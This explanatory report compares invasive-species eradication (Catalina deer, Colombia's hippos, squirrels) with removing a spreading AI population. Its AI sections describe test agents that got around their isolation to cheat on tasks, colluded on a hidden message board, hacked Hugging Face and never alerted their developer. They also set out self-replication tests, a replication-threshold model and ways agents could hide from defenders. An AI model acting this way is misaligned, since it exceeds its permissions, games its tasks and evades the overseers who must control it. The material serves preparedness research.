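A dispute over deer on Santa Catalina Island, off Los Angeles, was still in court in late 2026. Hunters' groups and officials introduced mule deer there around 1930 for sport. The Catalina Island Conservancy, a charity that owns nine-tenths of the island, wants to remove all of them because they eat native plants and stop seedlings from growing after fires. The Conservancy counted about 2,165 deer in its latest survey, according to its *Island Restoration*.

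The Conservancy first proposed shooting the deer from helicopters. Residents feared for their safety, and Los Angeles County's supervisors unanimously opposed the plan (LAist's *Catalina Island's Mule Deer Spared From Aerial Sharpshooters* describes their objections). The Conservancy dropped the plan in May 2024, although it considered aerial shooting the most effective method. It now plans to have marksmen shoot the deer from the ground over several years, using dogs and drones to find them.

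The dispute continued after that concession. California's wildlife department approved the new plan in January 2026. A month later, Los Angeles County demanded a halt in *Urgent Opposition* (2026) and objected to capturing deer with nets from helicopters, shooting at night and using dogs. A petition against the project grew from 18,000 signatures when the Conservancy gave up aerial shooting to more than 32,000 by September 2026 (Elustondo, 2026, *Juez permite eliminar casi 2,000 ciervos en California*).

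Hunting and animal welfare groups have also sued over the state's decision to exempt the deer permit from environmental review (Daily Journal's *Judge allows Catalina deer removal work to begin amid permit challenge* (2026)). The moth case concerned a similar exemption. In September the judge refused to stop a first cull of about 200 deer while the case continued. Full removal is due to start in June 2027 (Western Outdoor News' *Judge allows Catalina Island deer eradication plan to proceed*). A final ruling was due by about the end of November, but the court does not appear to have published one by early December.

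Eradicating Catalina's deer looks feasible. Hunters cleared the pigs from Santa Cruz, a larger island nearby, and by 2014 the Conservancy had removed all but three goats and one pig from Catalina itself (Los Angeles Times' *Nonnative mule deer now in Catalina Island Conservancy’s cross-hairs* (2014)). That article put the deer at about 2,400, so the delay has damaged vegetation but the herd has not grown. A long pause after the first cull would be riskier than the delay so far, because some survivors will have learnt to avoid hunters, as the goats on Raoul Island did.

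Opponents would prefer more recreational hunting, but hunters there have a poor record. In 2024 the Conservancy issued 754 permits, and hunters killed 379 deer, about 18% of the herd. The herd would replace those deer if it grew by more than about 21% a year.

The two sides also disagree about fire. County Supervisor Janice Hahn argues that brush will build up without deer, and points to a recent wildfire on Santa Rosa Island, which lost its deer after 2011. The Conservancy argues that deer make room for invasive grasses, which burn faster than native shrubs, and cites research on Catalina after a 2007 fire. That research is more relevant than a single fire on another island, which might have happened with or without deer, but it does not show how much fuel would build up in the first years after removal. The county is therefore right to ask for a fire plan.

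### Colombia's hippos

The drug trafficker Pablo Escobar brought about four hippos to his Colombian estate in the early 1980s. There are now more than 200 in and around the Magdalena river, and Semana's *Exclusivo* (2026) reports that there could be over 1,000 within a decade. That forecast may be too high. The population has grown by an average of about 9% a year since the hippos arrived, and it would have to grow by 17% or more a year to reach 1,000 in the next ten years.

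Scientists have recommended killing Colombia's hippos for decades. In 2009, when there were probably a few dozen at most, soldiers and hunters shot one with official permission. A photograph of them with the body caused an outcry, and the authorities stopped the hunt. That was probably the country's best chance to eradicate them, because a few dozen animals of that size would have been easy to find.

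Colombia's government changed its position repeatedly in 2026. An earlier administration had planned a cull, but the incoming environment minister opposed it in July (Pardo, *Hipopótamos de Pablo Escobar no serían sacrificados, aseguró ministro de Ambiente*, 2026). In November his ministry announced that it would kill ten hippos near populated areas within four months (MercoPress, *Colombia aplicará por primera vez la eutanasia a hipopótamos*, 2026). At least three people have been injured in the region, and one now uses a wheelchair. The pilot phase has about 500 million pesos, but the next phase needs more than 8 billion, which nobody has confirmed.

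Within days, a regional environmental agency received five *tutelas*, fast legal actions that Colombians can bring to defend constitutional rights. Noticias y Protagonistas' *Los animalistas entorpecen el plan de eutanasia de 10 hipopótamos en Colombia* (2026) reports that the claimants want officials to identify and mark the hippos they intend to kill. The agency's biodiversity chief, David Echeverri, replied that staff can't mark a hippo without capturing it first. The ministry has since asked 13 zoos and wildlife parks to take some of the animals.

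Courts can also push a slow agency to act. In September a judge granted a *tutela* on behalf of 23 pupils who travel to school by boat on a river where a hippo had appeared. The judge ordered the local environmental agency to decide what to do about the hippos (Muñoz Gutiérrez, 2026, *Conceden tutela por hipopótamo que amenaza caravana de 23 estudiantes en Antioquia*).

Killing ten hippos may make the river safer for those pupils, but it won't shrink the population. If a population of 200 grows by 9% a year, managers would have to remove more than 17 hippos a year to shrink it. If it grows by 17%, they would have to remove about 30. Eradication may still be possible, since hippos breed slowly and are easy to spot, but Colombia has no funded plan for it. The lawsuits are delaying a small control programme, but lack of money is the larger obstacle.

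### Objections to the killing itself

Some opponents would object even if a campaign were safe, cheap and effective. In *Conceptual and Ethical Considerations in Invasion Science*, Haubrock, Parker and colleagues describe three ways to judge such cases. Consequentialists compare outcomes, so they may accept killing if it prevents more harm. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve, and these may include killing animals that can suffer. Virtue ethicists ask what a compassionate and balanced person would do.

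A consequentialist may favour eradication over control because it can kill fewer animals in the long run. If hunters on Catalina kept killing 379 deer a year, within six years they would have killed more deer than now live there, and the killing would never end. The American Association of Wildlife Veterinarians supports complete removal, partly because deer on the island starve. The comparison of deaths is irrelevant to someone who rejects both hunting and eradication, and it does not favour eradication if the campaign fails, because the campaign's deaths are then added to those from the control that follows.

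Eradication can also hurt other animals and people. Poison and traps kill native species, as American fire ant spraying did on a vast scale. Some invaders have become useful. The redclaw, an Australian crayfish now living wild in parts of Africa, Asia and South America, damages fishing nets and threatens native wildlife, but it also gives poor communities protein and income. Removing it without replacing that income would hurt people who had little say in the decision.

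Haubrock and colleagues, themselves invasion scientists, add that their field has an incentive to present invasions as severe, because its funding depends on them. As the apple moth case suggests, this is a good reason to have outsiders check a forecast before the public has to live with spraying or felling, though the incentive doesn't make any particular forecast wrong.

Non-lethal methods can avoid some objections, but they take more work. ISPRA, Italy's environmental research institute, compared the Racconigi trial with a later project in a Genoa park, where staff sterilised grey squirrels instead of killing them. Removing 188 squirrels took two people eight days at Racconigi and four people 60 days in Genoa, or 15 times as many working days. Sterilisation explains only part of this difference, because 188 was about half the squirrels at Racconigi but nearly all of those in Genoa, and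 the last ones always take longer to catch. But sterilisation made the work possible in a city park where killing might have led to another lawsuit.

### What shortens the delay

Most of the evidence on how to shorten delays comes from individual cases. The large statistical studies of eradication couldn't test the effects of public support, legal powers or compensation, because too few campaign records cover them.

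The best supported measure is to agree legal powers in advance. Ministers in Darwin amended the fisheries law within two days, but few governments move so quickly. At Racconigi, explicit authority to remove squirrels would probably have defeated the illegal hunting charge, but not the cruelty charge. In England, officials can now offer a landowner an agreement to remove an invasive species, and impose an order if the owner refuses. New Zealand's biosecurity law gives inspectors broad rights of entry, and staff searched about 29,000 properties during the great white butterfly campaign.

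Compensation works best if owners know the terms before an invader arrives. Australian governments and farm industries have a standing agreement that sets out who pays for a response to a new plant pest and how growers recover their losses. A grower who expects payment has less reason to hide an infestation. Generous payments can also cost less than delay. In the earlier example, waiting a year cost managers $8.4 million in expected gains, while paying 1,000 owners $5,000 each to avoid the delay would have cost $5 million.

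The evidence on consultation is mixed. Genovesi's team consulted animal rights groups and still ended up in court. Strong opposition also delayed a later Italian squirrel project, but Regions4's *EC-SQUARE* (2019) reports that work in schools and public meetings contributed greatly to the project's success. On Sidney Island in British Columbia, a joint committee of residents, First Nations and government agencies chose in 2018 to eradicate the island's deer. 52% of residents voted in favour (Sierra Club's *Deer Eradication on Sidney Island*), and the first hunt took place in 2023.

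Managers can spend five years consulting the public about eradicating deer on an island, but that is too slow for an insect that spreads 10 km a year. For fast-spreading species, managers would have to hold most of the discussion before the species arrives, when they can ask which methods people would accept in their own streets and gardens without the pressure of imminent spraying.

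## What is known about AI systems that could spread and how they might be removed

Some researchers now ask whether AI systems could spread as invasive species do. They focus mostly on AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a web browser so they can carry out long tasks by themselves. An agent with enough access to computers can start other agents. If agents did this without permission, and faster than people shut them down, their numbers would grow.

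### What counts as an AI population

An AI population is a set of active AI systems whose members can add more active systems to it. This definition follows *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), which adapts the equations of population biology to AI.

They count only working AI systems as members. An unused stolen copy of a language model does not count, and neither does a computer that an agent has broken into but runs no AI on. A controller and its subagents count as one member if they act as one system. A new member must also be able to help add others.

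A population of AI systems can grow when its members start new systems, which needn't be exact copies of themselves, or recruit systems that are already running. It shrinks when people shut members down, or when members lose access to the computers they run on or use up their computing budget. As with animals, additions have to outpace losses, so one successful copy doesn't show that a population can sustain itself.

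### Replication in tests

Anyone with a language model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, can copy the model. It is harder for an AI agent to obtain a model, find a powerful enough computer, get the new system working and keep it running, all without human help.

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests covering these steps. The best language models could already manage many of the steps separately, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up new systems that would last. By May 2026 another group had published *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate*. Crawley and Tanaka cite it for the possibility that agents could break into other people's computers and run open-weight models there. Anyone can download these models, so an agent could add to a population without stealing its own weights.

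Success in a test doesn't show that an agent could do the same against well-defended computers, or that it would try. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has studied whether its models would copy their own weights to outside servers, but it used fictional scenarios. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that models may also behave differently in tests. A model that never tries to copy itself in a test might therefore still try elsewhere.

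### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could find and exploit software weaknesses. It had reduced their usual safeguards but had tried to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around those controls, mainly to look for ways to cheat on their tasks.

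*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Over one week, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents often recognised that hacking real companies was outside their assignment, but most carried on, and none alerted OpenAI. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) gives examples of their reasoning.

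The first message dates from 12 May. A team at OpenAI noticed the messages and some unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant these findings were. Staff rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the message board, but agents had set up another by 8 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, after a security alert. Most of the delay came after someone first noticed the problem, as with the seaweed in Monaco.

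By Crawley and Tanaka's definition, the group grew through recruitment. But the recruits were agents OpenAI was already running, and Greenblatt's summary does not describe any agent starting new ones elsewhere. OpenAI could remove the members by ending their runs, and it quarantined the weights of the main model involved. Removing them would have been much harder if they had been running on computers OpenAI didn't control.

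Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

AI agents have broken into real companies' systems, and hundreds of them have cooperated without permission. Nobody appears to have reported an AI population outside tests that sustains itself by adding systems faster than people remove them. Crawley and Tanaka wrote in October 2026 that they were predicting such growth before anyone had observed it. The lack of reports is only limited reassurance, because nobody has estimated how likely people are to detect a small AI population on stolen computers. OpenAI took weeks to understand what agents were doing on its own computers.

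### How cooperation could create a threshold

Crawley and Tanaka first consider agents that work alone. In each round, every agent tries to add new systems. An attempt succeeds with probability q and adds κ systems on average, while a fraction μ of the existing population is lost. The growth per member in each round is then:

κq − μ

The population grows only if q is greater than μ/κ, however many agents there are. For example, if κ is 1, q is 10% and μ is 20%, 100 agents add 10 and lose 20, while 1,000 agents add 100 and lose 200, so both populations shrink by 10%.

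The result changes if the agents work together on one attempt. The chance of success, p(N), then depends on the number of agents, N. If the attempt succeeds, the population gains κN systems, as it might if one discovery let every member add more. Growth per member becomes:

κp(N) − μ

More agents can explore more possible approaches and share what they find, so p(N) rises with N. Crawley and Tanaka treat the task as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each extra step multiplies the number of paths to explore, but also solves some of the cases that had defeated the agents so far. If a tested group of N₀ agents succeeds with probability p₀, the chance for a larger group is:

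p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

The exponent β measures how much the agents gain from cooperating. Each doubling of the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β). The population stops shrinking and starts to grow where p(N) equals μ/κ, which gives a threshold of:

N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

Populations below the threshold decline and those above it grow, as in animals with a strong Allee effect. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, where β is 0.035, a group of 16 agents has a 10% chance of success but needs 20% to replace its losses, so it declines. A group of more than about 463 grows, even though the individual agents are no more capable.

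The table applies their formula to other loss rates.

| Loss rate | Chance of success needed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter lower | 15% | 82 |
| As in the example | 20% | 463 |
| A quarter higher | 25% | 2,900 |
| Half as high again | 30% | 21,000 |
| Twice as high | 40% | 1.7 million |

Raising the loss rate by a quarter moves the threshold from 463 to about 2,900, so a population of 1,000 would shrink instead of growing. The threshold moves this far because cooperation helps only slightly in the example. Each doubling of the group cuts its chance of failure by about 2.4%, so the agents need several doublings to offset a modest increase in losses.

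Better agents lower the threshold. If the group of 16 had a 15% chance of success instead of 10%, the threshold would fall from 463 to about 90.

A safety test on a small group of AI agents could miss the danger from a large one. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16. Crawley and Tanaka want companies to increase the number of agents gradually in controlled settings, measure how the group's abilities change, and re-estimate the threshold for each new generation of models.

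### How far to trust the threshold

Crawley and Tanaka call their work a toy theory and warn that it isn't meant to give precise predictions about real AI populations. The figure of 463 comes from illustrative inputs, so the 1,200 agents in the OpenAI incident were not necessarily above any real threshold. The result also depends on several assumptions:

- The population loses the same fraction of its members in each round, whatever its size.
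- Computing power, stolen credentials and systems to recruit never run short.
- A successful attempt adds systems in proportion to the existing population.
- κ is greater than μ. Otherwise, the population can't grow even if every attempt succeeds.
- The agents' useful work increases in proportion to their number.
- The work needed rises exponentially with the depth of the search, and each small increase in depth solves the same fraction of the remaining cases.
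- The mix of models, tools and computing budgets stays the same as the population grows.

The assumption that defenders remove a constant share of the population is especially doubtful. They might remove a larger share of a big population because it is easier to notice. But if they can investigate only a fixed number of computers a day, they would remove a smaller share as the population grew.

Crawley and Tanaka tested other assumptions about how well large groups cooperate. If useful work grows more slowly than the group, the threshold in one example rises to about 1,700. If useful work levels off because the agents share a bottleneck, the threshold is about 550. With a slightly lower β, though, no population can grow in that case. If crowding eventually reduces the total work, only populations between about 760 and 2,600 grow.

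There is little evidence about the value of β. Crawley and Tanaka estimated it at 0.025 to 0.069, using published results for one, four and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws. The threshold in their main example is about 1,800 at the lower value and 88 at the higher one. At the higher value, raising the loss rate by a quarter increases the threshold only to 225. The test didn't measure whether agents could add members to a population, so the true β could lie outside this range.

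A population could also cross the threshold by chance, because each joint attempt either succeeds or fails, while the equations track only the average result. If κ is 1, a group of 300 in the main example has about a 19% chance of success in each round. One success would add 300 members while the group lost 60, leaving 540, which is above the threshold. A group above the threshold could also fall below it after a run of failures. Companies would need to keep the population well below any threshold they estimated.

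### Plans for regaining control

Governments have begun to treat AI as a possible cause of national emergencies. China's February 2025 emergency response plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises run by RAND, a US research institute, in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

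In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes containment, then removal, then recovery for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly. Containment means cutting the AI systems off from what they need to operate, such as data centres, networks or electricity. It allows for the systems surviving, provided they can't act freely, much as an invasive species can survive inside a containment line.

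The plan has three classes of containment, with increasing collateral costs.

| Class | Typical measures | Likely collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, shutting down at most one data centre | Mostly local |
| 1 | Shutting down cloud regions, cutting parts of networks, disabling autonomous robots | Severe economic damage and possible failure of supply chains |
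| 2 | Emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power | Disruption to medical care, food and water for billions of people |

OpenAI's response in July appears to fit Class 0, since it mainly involved stopping its own tests and securing its own systems.

For accidents, such as AI systems reacting to one another too quickly for people to intervene, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading. Automatic triggers are generally unsuitable when an AI system is actively resisting control, because a false alarm could itself cause a catastrophe. In those cases, officials would escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they had verified that it was safe to lift.

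Authorities would then have to remove the AI systems before lifting containment, because dormant copies could otherwise restart the incident. Replacing the affected computers and networks would give almost complete confidence that the systems were gone, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this except after an extreme disaster.

Recovery means repairing the damage from the AI and from the response to it, and keeping legitimate government working. Gruetzemacher recommends preparing food, medicine and power supplies in advance, partly because leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know people can survive it.

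Gruetzemacher suggests using each class of containment once the damage from the AI is about as great as the damage the measure would cause. That could mean acting too late against a growing population, just as judging a new invasive species by this year's damage understates the value of eradicating it. Officials would do better to compare the cost of a shutdown with the damage they expect if they wait. Gruetzemacher does recognise that timing matters, and describes a short period after a capable system escapes when it still depends on computers that people can identify.

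The plan leaves out how officials would detect an incident and verify that it was real, and has little on international coordination. Somani and colleagues, also at RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend agreed definitions and warning signs, regular exercises, and better tracking of computing resources. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a scale of five warning levels. The lowest applies only when there is no sign of lost control, even in research or testing, so the events of July 2026 would seem to rule it out.

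Once AI systems have spread around the world, the options for removing them look poor. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers three: disabling electronics with nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI to hunt or compete with the rogue systems. The explosions might not disable well-shielded computers, but they could cripple power grids and might provoke nuclear retaliation. The internet has too many separate routes for a shutdown to be fully effective, and essential services depend on it. The AI for hunting or competing with rogue systems doesn't exist yet and might itself escape control. Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, so prevention matters most. Gruetzemacher is more hopeful that such incidents can be managed, but mainly if societies prepare in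 advance.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, put more weight on limiting what AI systems can do. They advise developers and governments to decide which settings are too risky, give each system only the tools and permissions its task requires, and have emergency plans that are easy to carry out. These limits could reduce how many systems an agent can add and how much damage it can do. But OpenAI had already denied many of its agents internet access and contact with one another, so such restrictions help only if the agents can't get around them.

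## Whether the eradication results apply to a spreading AI population

The eradication record suggests an argument for acting quickly against a spreading AI population:

1. A population gets harder to remove as its extent grows.
2. Its extent grows while people wait.
3. A spreading AI population would grow quickly.
4. So there would be little time to remove it.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it is vague about how much time is "little". The biological evidence is measured in hectares and years, and neither unit is much use for software.

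### What would replace hectares

The first premise holds for weeds largely because crews have to search all the ground where a plant might grow. For AI, the closest equivalent to infested area is the number of computers running members of the population, but the difficulty of removal can also depend on who controls those computers. OpenAI was able to stop hundreds of agents in July 2026 because they were running on its own systems. A thousand agents in one company's data centre may be easier to remove than 50 agents on 50 home computers.

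The number of owners is probably a better measure. If each owner has an independent 99% chance of clearing their machines, the chance that all of them succeed is 90% with ten owners, 37% with 100, and less than one in 20,000 with 1,000. If the machines are in several countries, different police forces and courts also have to cooperate.

Stored copies of the model can also restart the population, as buried seeds restart a weed. Unlike seeds, which eventually die, the copies can last as long as somebody keeps them.

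None of these measures can be converted to hectares. The 1,000-hectare rule for weeds reflects how long Californian crews took to search land, and the four-year result averages over viruses, beetles and shrubs. A security team could not use either to judge whether 1,000 infected machines are too many or four days is too long.

The first premise is also weaker where one action can reach every member of a population. Helicopters cleared rats from over 100,000 hectares of South Georgia by dropping bait across the whole area. A cloud company that cuts off a stolen account, or a software company that updates every machine at once, has a similar advantage.

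### How fast an AI population might grow

The second premise is true only while the population is growing. If losses exceed additions, the population shrinks during a delay, and if it has already filled every computer it can reach, its size stays the same.

There is very little evidence for the third premise. The equations that Crawley and Tanaka use imply a doubling time, but it depends on how long agents take over each attempt to add new systems. If that time is τ, a population of agents that work alone doubles in:

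doubling time = 0.69τ / (κq − μ)

If an attempt has a 30% chance of success (q), each success adds one system (κ), and the population loses 20% of its systems each round (μ), the population doubles in about seven rounds. That is seven hours if a round takes an hour, but seven weeks if it takes a week. Nobody appears to have measured the length of a round (τ) for agents spreading outside tests.

If the agents cooperate, growth can also speed up. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, a large group eventually succeeds at almost every attempt, and with the same κ and μ it would double in less than one round. Early measurements could therefore underestimate how fast the population will later grow.

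Agents can copy a model's files quickly, but each new copy needs a computer powerful enough to run it. Hackers already steal computing power to mine cryptocurrency, which Crawley and Tanaka treat as a precedent. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) argues that each generation of models brings self-replication closer to being possible on cheap, widely available hardware, and that containment will be much harder once it is.

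### Measuring delay in doublings

The relation between delay and growth may carry over from biology even though the hectares and years don't. While a population grows exponentially, a delay multiplies it by:

growth during the delay = 2^(delay / doubling time)

| Doubling time | Growth in 1 day | Growth in 7 days | Growth in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2-fold | 128-fold | About 1 billion-fold |
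| 3 days | 26% | 5-fold | About 1,000-fold |
| 10 days | 7% | 62% | 8-fold |
| 137 days (early *Caulerpa* off Monaco) | 0.5% | 4% | 16% |

The longhorned beetle population in Kent doubled only about six times in the roughly ten years it went unnoticed. An AI population that doubled every ten days would grow as much in two months, and one that doubled daily would take six days. In the OpenAI incident, 68 days passed between the first message on the agents' unauthorised board and the start of the shutdown. A population doubling every ten days would have grown more than 100-fold in that time, although those agents weren't starting copies of themselves elsewhere.

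If defenders know how many members they could remove (M) and how many there are now (N), the time they have left is:

doubling time × log₂(M/N)

Suppose responders could clear 10,000 machines and have found the population on 100. If those are all it occupies, it can double 6.6 times before it exceeds their capacity, which would take about a week at one doubling a day and about two months at one every ten days. If they have found only an eighth of the population, three of those doublings have already happened. Twice as many staff would allow only one more doubling, so starting sooner would usually be better than preparing a bigger response when the population is growing fast.

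Hardware limits would stop this growth long before it reached a billion-fold. If 100 agents double daily and can reach a million suitable computers, they would fill all of them in about 13 days. Cutting the response delay from 30 days to 15 would therefore still leave a million agents to remove, whereas cutting it to 5 days would leave 3,200. Securing half the computers in advance would halve the population that a late response faces.

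These formulas give the size of the population, not the chance of removing it. Researchers have estimated how the odds of success fall as insects and weeds cover more ground, but nobody appears to have done this for AI. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes a role-playing exercise in which the players shut down servers worldwide. This took several months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, so the players judged that they had lost. The exercise illustrates the argument clearly but is not evidence for it, because the outcome depended on what the players assumed the AI could do.

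### Conficker after six years

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, provide better evidence about a spreading AI population than weeds or rats do. Security researchers first detected the Conficker worm in November 2008. It entered Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had just fixed, but by January 2009 a third of machines still didn't have the fix. A new version also spread through USB sticks and shared folders. The worm turned off Windows updates and common antivirus programs, which made it harder to remove.

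Machines infected with Conficker checked 250 newly generated web addresses every day for instructions. The attackers needed to register only one, so defenders had to block them all. A coalition called the Conficker Working Group began doing this in early 2009 and mostly succeeded, although two small errors in March let the attackers update some machines. The new version could choose from 50,000 addresses a day. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes a containment effort that lasted nearly a year.

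The attackers lost control of most of the infected machines and eventually abandoned them, but the worm was still there.

| Date | Conficker infections | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2010 | Well over 6 million systems | Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker* |
| Around the end of 2010 | Typical peak across 62 countries | Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* |
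| 2014 | Nearly 1 million machines | Asghari and colleagues |
| 2015 | Over 700,000 internet addresses | DomainTools |

These counts aren't strictly comparable, because one machine can appear under several internet addresses and several machines can share one.

Asghari and colleagues used records from the blocked web addresses, which logged infected machines when they connected. They found that infections fell by a median of 37% a year after the peak. At that rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall below one. Even in the fastest countries, where infections fell by 50% a year, it would take 20 years.

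Asghari and colleagues think the worm's infections peaked because it ran out of vulnerable machines. A new defence doesn't appear to have caused the peak, since Microsoft had released all the relevant fixes by early 2009 and the worm kept spreading for well over a year afterwards. In the median country, infections peaked at only about 0.1% of broadband subscribers, so most computers were never open to infection.

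Several countries had set up national centres to help internet providers warn customers and clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker infections fell faster in those countries. Two North American providers told them that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others caught the worm again soon after removing it. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than people replaced the versions of Windows it infected. It effectively had a refuge in computers whose owners neither updated them nor answered warnings.

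Conficker infections peaked about 5.5 times as high in countries with a lot of unlicensed software as in countries with little, after adjusting for the versions of Windows in use. People with unlicensed copies often turn off automatic updates, which plausibly explains the difference, although the evidence is a correlation between countries. This suggests that a fix can reach every machine at once only if the owners allow automatic updates.

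Emotet, a later malicious program that spread mainly by email, was easier to remove. In January 2021 police in several countries took over the servers that controlled it. They then used its own update system to reach most of the infected machines at once, sending them a file that uninstalled Emotet that April. But the police couldn't stop people from releasing it again, and by November criminals had begun rebuilding it through computers infected with another program.

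It is hard to tell from these cases how difficult an AI population would be to eradicate. Machines infected with Conficker were mostly harmless once they lost contact with the attackers, so owners and internet providers had little reason to clean them. People would probably work harder to remove an AI population that was doing damage. A language model also uses far more computing power than a worm, which makes it easier to notice and limits the machines it can run on. But agents that make their own decisions don't need instructions from a central server, so blocking web addresses would not make them harmless.

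### The six criteria applied to AI

The table applies Bomford and O'Brien's criteria to two imagined AI populations. The answers are rough judgements, like theirs for goats, rabbits and foxes.

| Criterion | In a few known data centres | On hacked computers in many countries |
|---|---|---|
| Removal outpaces increase | Yes | Uncertain |
| No new arrivals | Uncertain | No |
| Every member at risk | Probably | Probably not |
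| Detectable at low numbers | Probably | Probably not |
| Benefits justify the cost | Probably | Uncertain |
| Authority to act | Probably | No |

The share of machines that defenders must clear each time depends on how often they act and how fast the population grows. If the population doubles daily and defenders clear machines once a week, they have to remove more than 99.2% each time to stop it growing. If they clear machines every day, they need to remove just over half. If the population doubles only every ten days, defenders who act weekly have to remove about 38%. Automated removal could therefore make eradication much more likely, provided the agents don't learn to avoid it.

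New arrivals are a harder problem, because fresh escapes can sustain a population even while every existing lineage is dying out (*Evolutionary AI Control*, 2026). For example, if each week defenders halve the population and then 50 more agents escape, the population settles at 100. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so nobody could realistically delete every copy that might restart a population. The best achievable result would probably be complete removal followed by continuing work against new arrivals, as with Britain's ruddy ducks. Defenders could still make old copies less dangerous by fixing the flaws that let them spread.

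Unlike coypus, which can live in the wild, every member of an AI population runs on hardware that somebody owns and powers. The most capable models need expensive chips that are mostly in large data centres, and the companies that run those data centres can inspect accounts and switch machines off. This is the best reason to think that people could remove an AI population, but it weakens as smaller models improve. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* argues that there is no single off switch once agents leave the systems they started on.

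AI agents could also hide on purpose by staying silent, using little power or leaving stored copies on devices that nobody checks. Machines infected with Conficker contacted servers every day, which gave defenders an index of how many were left. Repeating the same search would not find hidden agents, as with the squirrels in Thetford forest that never entered a trap.

Authority may be the criterion furthest from being met. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that no party could enforce a shutdown across many organisations once a population was loose. It suggests that companies limit in advance how many agents they run and how much those agents can spend. The Conficker Working Group coordinated companies in many countries, but it only had to block web addresses. Shutting down whole data centres or networks, as in the emergency plans for AI, would hurt far more people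 and need much clearer legal powers.

### Published comparisons with invasive species

A few writers have compared AI with invasive species. DiscoPosse's *Beware of the AI Cane Toads* (2026), a post on a personal blog, likens AI to the toads that Australian sugar growers imported in the 1930s to eat beetles. The toads mostly ignored the beetles and spread across the continent. The comparison is apt in that both are hard to recall once released. But toads breed by themselves, whereas AI systems have so far spread mainly because people choose to use them.

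TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* makes the comparison in its headline, but the article discusses bacteria that resist antibiotics and pests that resist pesticides. It reports on *Evolvable AI*, a paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that separates "breeder" scenarios, where people control which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where systems compete in the open. The researchers worry that any imperfect attempt at eradication would leave the systems best at evading it. Similarly, the goats that survived each cull on Raoul Island had learnt to avoid hunters. AI agents might learn faster, because one that found a way to hide could share it with the others.

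That argument holds only if the agents differ or learn. If they are identical copies with no lasting memory, a method that catches one should catch most of the rest, which would make them easier to eradicate than goats.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich prefer a comparison with domestic animals. In *The Selfish Machine*, they agree that AI systems reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger, but point out that companies and customers currently select AI for being helpful and obedient, as farmers select livestock. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts that AI systems will probably go feral at some point and would be very hard to remove completely. He expects the result to resemble the contest between computer viruses and antivirus companies, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe.

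In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues answer that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests, and that governments should act before one escapes because society could collapse in the worst case. They add that even controlled breeding can go wrong, since testers can't rule out rare failures in complex systems.

Boudry is right that malware is a closer comparison than toads or bacteria. The history of malware offers some reassurance about catastrophe but much less about eradication, because Conficker survived a well-organised campaign against it even though its makers had abandoned it. The OpenAI incident, which became public after this exchange, partly supports each side. Agents trained to be useful still attacked a real company, but their developer could turn them off.

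Other critics question whether an AI population would resemble an invasive species. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* points out that species can also live together to their mutual benefit. That is a fair objection to assuming harm, but agents running on stolen computers would already be taking resources from the owners.

*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for measurable signs that an AI system has become able to evolve, so that regulators know when to restrict it. The most useful measurement for deciding how fast to respond would be how quickly a population of agents can double under realistic defences. Companies could estimate this in closed test networks, although agents might spread faster or slower on the open internet.
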